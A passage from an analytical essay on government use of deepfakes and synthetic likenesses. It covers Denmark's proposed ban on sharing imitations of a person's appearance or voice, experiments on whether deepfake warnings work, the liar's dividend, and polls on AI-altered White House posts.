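Denmark has proposed a more direct answer, but it is not yet law. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted that parliament still had to approve the bill, and parliament is not known to have done so by early December. Earlier drafts missed their planned start dates of 31 March and 1 July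 2026, the first set in a July 2025 draft and the second in a later one, as recorded in the European IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules* (2026).

Denmark's bill would make it unlawful to share a realistic digital imitation of someone's appearance or voice without their consent. This rule is section 73a of the Copyright Act in the version Denmark sent to the Commission. It would apply even if the person is not famous and the imitation does not advertise anything. A separate rule would protect performers against imitations of their performances.

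Section 73a of the 2025 draft published by the Danish parliament, Folketinget, protects everyone, including foreigners, but the draft's rule for performers covers only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area. Under this wording, an Albanian actor living in Albania could object in Denmark to a copy of her face, but not to a copy of her stage performance.

The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reports that the drafts protect a person's likeness for 50 years after death. This would help the family of a soldier who wasn't famous more than California's law or the NO FAKES bill would, because the likeness wouldn't need commercial value or continued public use to be protected.

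Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) calls modelling this protection on copyright a significant departure. European personality rights have traditionally been defensive, and people cannot transfer them. If courts allow the outright sale of the new right, actors who need money could lose control of their faces, as some already have under contracts to pose for avatar companies.

The rule does not apply to imitations that are mainly satire, parody or criticism of power or society, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) confirms that the October bill keeps both the exception and its limit. A parliamentary question published by Folketinget raised the think tank Justitia's concern that Danish law does not clearly define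 misinformation, so the limit might discourage legitimate satire. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants courts to draw it. She told B.T. that someone had turned her selfie into a video in which she seemed to speak, and that this felt like a violation even if the maker called it satire.

The section has no exemption for public bodies. It forbids making the imitation available to the public and does not limit the ban to particular people or bodies, so a Danish ministry should need consent like anyone else. A ministry that mocked a protester would also have difficulty defending the imitation as criticism of power, since the ministry holds the power. A protester awaiting trial could also argue that a false picture endangered her right to a fair trial.

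The quoted wording contains no military exclusion either. A Danish unit that posted a fake video of an enemy general on an open channel would seem to break the rule, though the general is unlikely to sue in Denmark. If the unit sent the video only to his soldiers' phones, it could argue that it had not made the video available to the general public.

Labelling a video as AI-generated might weaken the claim of the person it imitates. Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act* explains that the draft rule for performers covers only realistic imitations that people could mistake for the real thing, and that a clear AI notice lowers this risk. If courts read section 73a this way, a ministry could label its video of Lind to comply with the AI Act, then argue that the label also removed the need for her consent. Courts should reject that argument, because section 73a forbids realistic imitations and a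 labelled imitation can still be realistic.

Mondaq adds that the performers' rule covers publication but not production, so even a successful claimant might not be able to make the publisher delete the voice model. The drafts rely on civil claims and removal by platforms, with no criminal penalty for posting an imitation. Once imitations are illegal, people can report them under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content. By comparison, Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* points out that the American Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a victim reports it.

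## What experiments and surveys show about public trust

The EU's disclosure rule protects people only if viewers can disregard a video they know is a deepfake. In recent experiments, about half of viewers who had read a warning still relied on the fake.

Arguments about official fakes often run four claims together. The evidence for each differs in strength and in who sent the message:

1. Synthetic speech persuades people even when they know it is synthetic. Researchers have tested this with invented characters and with politicians.
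2. A message from a recreated dead person affects audiences differently from other messages. The tests used public-interest campaigns and famous scientists.
3. Fakes help speakers dismiss true evidence, an advantage that scholars call the liar's dividend. The main tests used American politicians.
4. A government that uses AI loses public trust. One experiment did have a government as the user, but it used AI to run services, not to publish videos.

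None of these experiments showed people a synthetic likeness that a government had published. Conclusions about official messaging are therefore inferences, except those based on a few poll answers about President Trump's posts.

### Known fakes still persuade

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with videos of confessions. In the first two, which had 175 and 275 American participants, a fictional local official named John Carter admits in a bar that he took a bribe, apparently unaware of the camera. One actor performed the scene, and the researchers put another actor's face on him. Some participants first read a warning that this video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. A control group saw a version in which slot machine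 noise drowned out the confession. The third experiment, with 223 people in the UK, used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, who confesses to eating meat.

Participants then said whether the person was guilty and why. The table shows the share of participants in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
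|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of Carter | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video of Carter | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Deepfake of Palmer | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Real video of Palmer | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

In the control group, 10% thought Carter guilty because of the video. Among people specifically warned that it was a deepfake, 47% still relied on it, so the warning removed only about half of the video's effect.

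On a seven-point scale of guilt, that group's average rating was still 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). In the first experiment, the gap was almost a full standard deviation. Both effects are substantial, but the groups in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 people each, and the true gap there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.05 standard deviations. The third experiment had no muffled version, so it shows that the warning helped but not how much influence remained.

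In the first experiment, 52 people read the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 54% of them used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. Disbelief in the warning therefore does not explain the result.

A more serious objection is that Carter is a fictional character, and some participants may have taken the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it.

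Participants also knew nothing else about Carter. Ukrainian soldiers in 2022 knew a good deal about Zelensky, which made a false surrender easier to reject. But most people who saw the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears had probably never heard of her, so the findings about Carter are a better guide to her case. Many viewers might still have come away with the impression that she was frightened, even if a caption had disclosed that the tears were false.

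Some research on real politicians has produced similar results. PsyPost describes a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations, though the damage had largely faded by the end of the week. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a fake witness who accuses someone of a crime. Giving viewers further reasons to distrust the witness did not make the deepfake warning more effective.

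Some evidence also suggests that people take in labels well. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, participants watched labelled videos of President Biden, some real and some fake. They later gave the right source for 94% of the fake statements and 84% of the real ones. But these results measure memory, and many of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants relied on the video even though they also knew it was fake.

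Isabel Gallegos and her colleagues gave 1,601 Americans short written arguments about policies such as drug imports. An AI label did not stop the arguments from persuading people, PsyPost reports. This is less troubling than the result for confessions, because an argument about drug imports can be sound whoever wrote it.

A synthetic endorsement combines an argument with a person's apparent support for it. Suppose Marta Lind, the invented rescue pilot, says in a labelled video that the coast guard pays well and that she would join again. A viewer can reasonably believe the remark about pay, which is easy to check, but should disregard the one about joining. These experiments do not separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the apparent support, so it is unclear how much of a labelled endorsement's influence would come from viewers mistakenly treating that support as real.

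Labels can also distort how people judge other material. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews an experiment in which labels lowered belief in false claims paired with AI-generated pictures. The labels also made participants more doubtful of true claims with labelled pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. A ministry that labels an AI illustration of a true announcement may therefore lose some credibility, while a rival that misuses a genuine photograph may gain some. According to the same review, labels that warn of possible deception discourage people from sharing misinformation more effectively than labels that only disclose the use of AI.

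### Invented soldiers and real families

Participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments read the warning before they saw the video. On social media, a label appears alongside everything else on the screen, so it is much easier to miss.

Tuquero (2026), in *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI videos of American service members during the Iran war. The accounts had more than 174,000 followers, and their fake military videos had 29.6 million views. In a typical clip, a crying soldier speaks to their parents or partner. In one, a soldier standing in the snow tells her parents not to worry and asks whether she has earned a follow yet. The platforms removed the accounts after PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that published the article, asked about them.

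Some of the videos had AI labels, but commenters did not seem to realise they were fake. This suggests that laboratory studies overstate how well labels work in practice. However, the comments are weak evidence of how many people were fooled, because viewers who recognised a fake may have scrolled past without commenting, and some comments may be automated.

Many of the video makers appear to want money. Viral videos can earn income from the platforms, and some accounts direct viewers to shops or to sites that may steal personal information. Tuquero does not link any of the accounts to a government. The soldiers appear to be invented, but an unfamiliar face may still belong to a real person. Tuquero's sources include a France 24 report that fake videos of Ukrainian soldiers used the faces of Russian streamers.

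Other makers exploit real casualties. Ellen Gustafson, who runs We the Veterans & Military Families, has been tracking the reuse of dead soldiers' images, according to Task & Purpose's *Military families face waves of AI videos meant to sow discord*. She has also seen fake fundraising pages and AI pictures of statues in Tehran depicting the dead Americans.

The videos reach military families who urgently need accurate information. Corie Weathers, an Army spouse, told Task & Purpose that families mostly want to know whether their relative is safe or about to deploy. They see real war news and cinematic AI combat scenes alongside military posts praising the forces, and she finds the mixture very confusing. Shannon Razsadin of the Military Family Advisory Network told Tuquero that the fakes undermine trust in the sources families rely on, because military branches and support groups send them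 verified news on the same platforms.

This is a plausible account of how private fakes could damage honest official messages. Razsadin and Weathers hear from many families, but they report their own observations, and neither article measures whether families now believe the military less. The videos are also not evidence of what happens when a government publishes a fake itself. A family that discovers a fraudster's video can blame the fraudster and check an official account for the truth. If the official account posted the fake, the family can no longer rely on it to check.

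### Persuasion by the dead

*Let the Dead Talk*, by Hang Lu and Haoran Chris Chu, is an early study of what they call "deepfake resurrection", in which a dead person appears to speak. It came out in August 2023, according to the University of Florida's *Chris Chu Co-Authors Research Papers on Deepfake Narratives*. Lu and Chu used messages against drunk driving and domestic violence, which few viewers would oppose. The videos still had a negative effect on persuasion about policy changes for both issues, according to *Deepfakes for Good*, the National University of Singapore's report of a talk by Lu.

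This result may surprise people who expect a dead victim to be especially persuasive. Viewers may resist the request because they feel that somebody is using the victim to manipulate them.

A later experiment, *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, gave 813 people the life story of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie in the first person, either as a deepfake video or as text with the same words. The text produced more "transportation", the feeling of being drawn into a story, than the video did. Poor animation could account for some of the difference. The scientists only told their life stories, so the study offers little evidence about how people respond when a recreated person asks them to support something.

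These results are consistent with the reactions of the South Korean parents, who saw their own sons. The participants in an experiment are strangers to the person shown, which makes them more like the general public that a ministry reaches when it broadcasts the film. The Arizona judge who praised the AI video of Chris Pelkey was also a stranger, and the video moved him, but he is a single case and had also heard about Pelkey from other sources.

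The evidence is too limited to predict how the public would respond to a synthetic likeness of a fallen soldier endorsing a war. Lu and Chu's study is the closest because its videos sought support for a policy, but that policy concerned road safety, which is much less divisive than war, and the study did not test a defence ministry as the sender. A ministry has no good reason to assume that the likeness would be more persuasive than a letter the soldier wrote.

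### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend". They argued that once people know about deepfakes, a guilty person can more easily call real evidence fake. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea through five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Participants learned of an embarrassing or insensitive remark made by one of four real former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Some participants read a report of the remark, and others watched the video. In most of the studies, the politician then either said nothing or called the story false. Politicians who denied the story either stressed that it is hard to know what is true these days or blamed political opponents and invited supporters to rally behind them.

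Both replies worked against written reports. In the combined results of the four studies that compared them with silence, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first study, 44% of readers opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician claimed the report was misinformation. Voters from the other party also became less opposed, which Schiff and colleagues had not expected.

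Video was much harder to deny. Each of the two replies was tested in two studies, and three of the four tests found no significant gain. The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That study took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling may have been stronger. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen by then, from 22% to 8%.

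The replies also had no significant effect on trust in the media. Trust may have been too low to fall much further, since only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no reply said they trusted the media. Belief that the politician had really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35% in the last study, which asked about this most clearly, but earlier studies with vaguer questions found no significant change.

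Politicians who claimed misinformation did better than those who apologised, and at least as well as those who issued a plain denial. If a plain denial works about as well, fear of fakes may add little to the liar's dividend.

Clark and Lewandowsky also told some participants that a real video was a deepfake. In the table above, that false warning cut the share who relied on Carter's real confession from 90% to 66%. It cut the share for Palmer's only from 83% to 79%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The warning seemed to come from a platform, which has less obvious reason to lie than the person confessing. A false label from a neutral party may therefore do more damage than a politician's own denial.

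All the data from Schiff and colleagues are at least four years old. Convincing fake video is now cheap to make, so viewers have better reason to doubt footage, and the reassuring result for video may no longer hold. The experiments also concerned politicians trying to save their reputations after offensive remarks, not a government accused of killing civilians. They did not test whether a speaker who has published fakes becomes less believable when calling something else fake. That experiment would be useful because the White House has published at least one altered photograph of a real event.

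### Photographs of graves

During the Iran war, people dismissed authentic evidence of civilian deaths as AI-generated. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a school in the southern port of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, including at least 110 schoolchildren. A few days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that the photograph was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*).

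This differs from the situation Schiff and colleagues tested, because the accounts that called the picture fake were not accused of anything. They were hostile to the government that had published it. The United States stood to benefit from their doubts whether or not it encouraged them.

Alimardani and Rigot blame decades of official lying for much of the disbelief. During the attacks of June 2025, some Iranians assumed that the regime was exaggerating or inventing the death toll until they saw the damage themselves. While fake emergency alerts were circulating, many people also distrusted Israel's warnings to leave parts of Tehran, even though wrongly dismissing one could be fatal.

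The case of the graves shows that a government can publish a true photograph of a terrible event and still face public claims that it is fake. It does not show how common the disbelief was, because the accounts that called the photograph fake may represent few people. AI's contribution is also unclear, since opponents who already thought the regime lied about everything might have called the same picture staged 20 years ago. The AI-edited portrait of Mojtaba Khamenei appeared in the same month, but nobody has shown that it made anyone doubt the photograph of the graves.

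Researchers who study such disputes through online comments struggle to separate suspicion of AI from ordinary political distrust. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of footage from Sudan, sorts comments under posts and places both people who doubt the footage and people who doubt the accompanying story in its "distrusting" category. A separate category covers those who do not care whether the footage is a deepfake, similar to the Nairobi student who knowingly shared fake videos of Captain Traoré.

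People without a press office can also be accused of being fake. Saeed Ismail, a displaced 22-year-old in Gaza, went online to raise money to feed his family. Bluesky users said he was AI-generated because the English words on his blanket were garbled, but manufacturers often print meaningless English on cheap textiles. Ismail spent hours arguing that he was real.

### Does using AI cost a government trust?

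The best experiment on government use of AI found that its effect on trust depends on what people hear about the AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave people in the UK short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail assessments handled by either humans or AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but also made people feel less in control.

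Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when the description stressed that nobody could tell how the system reached its decisions, that the state could no longer manage without it, or that citizens had no good way to challenge the result. So a government does not lose trust simply by using AI. But people valued AI for making a service quicker or cheaper, and a ministry that scripts a synthetic likeness of a veteran offers viewers no comparable benefit.

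For public messages, the timing of disclosure seems to matter most. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested reactions to AI-generated public health messages with 1,500 participants. People who learned at the start that AI had created a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of its information, but they did not think less of the institution. Those who learned this only afterwards trusted the source much less and saw it as less transparent. If nobody mentioned AI, audiences did not suspect it in professional-quality messages.

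An official who cares only about the current campaign therefore has a reason to stay silent and hope that nobody finds out. Silence is riskier when the message contains a synthetic likeness, because the person imitated, or a relative, knows that it is false and has good reason to say so. The widow of José Lavat spoke to a newspaper after Mexico's electoral institute used what sounded like his voice. Public health messages often come from government agencies, but hospitals and charities send them too, and the experiment concerned the use of AI in general, not the use of somebody's face without permission.

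Research on other senders mostly agrees. *The transparency dilemma* finds that, in tasks from communications to art, people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Trust falls further when somebody else exposes the use than when the user admits it. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, Li and Lu found that news organisations lost trust by using generated images instead of photographs. Readers were more forgiving when the stated reason was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money. A ministry that disguises an informant's face could probably expect some of the same tolerance.

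Other studies found smaller effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) showed a representative sample of British adults an article about a major policy proposal. The AI label made the article seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that only some disclosures lowered readers' trust in news. About two thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures. The study had only 40 participants, too few to be conclusive.

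### Polls after the White House posts

In YouGov's *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026), 74% of the 1,127 people asked said it was unacceptable for a president to post AI-altered content about real events, and 10% said it was acceptable. The share who found it unacceptable was 91% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 57% among Republicans. Of the 40 possible presidential actions in the survey, only defying the Supreme Court was acceptable to fewer people. YouGov conducted the survey from 2 to 5 February, less than two weeks after the White House posted the altered arrest photograph.

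In an earlier poll, from October 2025, YouGov (2025) showed 1,091 adults three obviously fantastical AI videos that Trump had posted. Of the respondents, 70% disapproved of his posting a video in which he drops sewage on protesters from a fighter jet, 69% disapproved of one in which Barack Obama is arrested in the Oval Office, and 66% disapproved of one showing a golden statue of Trump in Gaza. The Obama result is unusually relevant to official messaging because the video is a synthetic likeness of a real person posted by a serving president.

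Republicans approved of the Obama video by 48% to 38%, yet a few months later a majority of them rejected altered content about real events. They may distinguish between a cartoonish fantasy and a false record, as critics of the arrest photograph did. But the question in the first poll named Trump and the one in the second was about any president, which could also explain the difference.

Neither poll measured trust. Someone who finds a post unacceptable may still believe the next hurricane announcement, or may have stopped believing the White House years ago. YouGov did not ask the February question before the photograph appeared, so the results cannot show whether the photograph changed anyone's mind.

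Trust in official information has fallen. USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) reports that 11% of Americans trusted what federal agencies told them that year, down from 18% two years earlier. None of the other 14 sources in the poll lost as much trust. The drop is hard to attribute to the AI posts, because the same period included a change of president and the dismantling of parts of the federal bureaucracy. Fake arrest photographs are also unlikely to explain why distrust of federal information about education rose from 37% in 2019 to 53% (Fortune, 2026).

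AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August. Only 22% thought AI would make it easier to know which information about the government is true, and 20% said it was easy to check whether AI-generated information is accurate.

Objections to a particular post may also have little to do with AI. After Trump posted an AI image of himself as Jesus, a May 2026 poll found that white Christians' approval of him had declined. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a voter who found the posts offensive because "there is only one Jesus", and she would presumably have objected even if the image had been made without AI.

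A direct test of official likenesses would not be hard to run. Researchers could show people a message from a real ministry in which an actor, with her consent, appears to praise a policy. One group would see genuine footage, a second would see a labelled synthetic version, and a third would see the same labelled version with a note that she had not agreed to the words. A fourth would see the synthetic version without a label and learn a day later that it was synthetic. A week after that, everyone would read a true and important announcement from the same ministry, and the researchers would ask whether they believed it.
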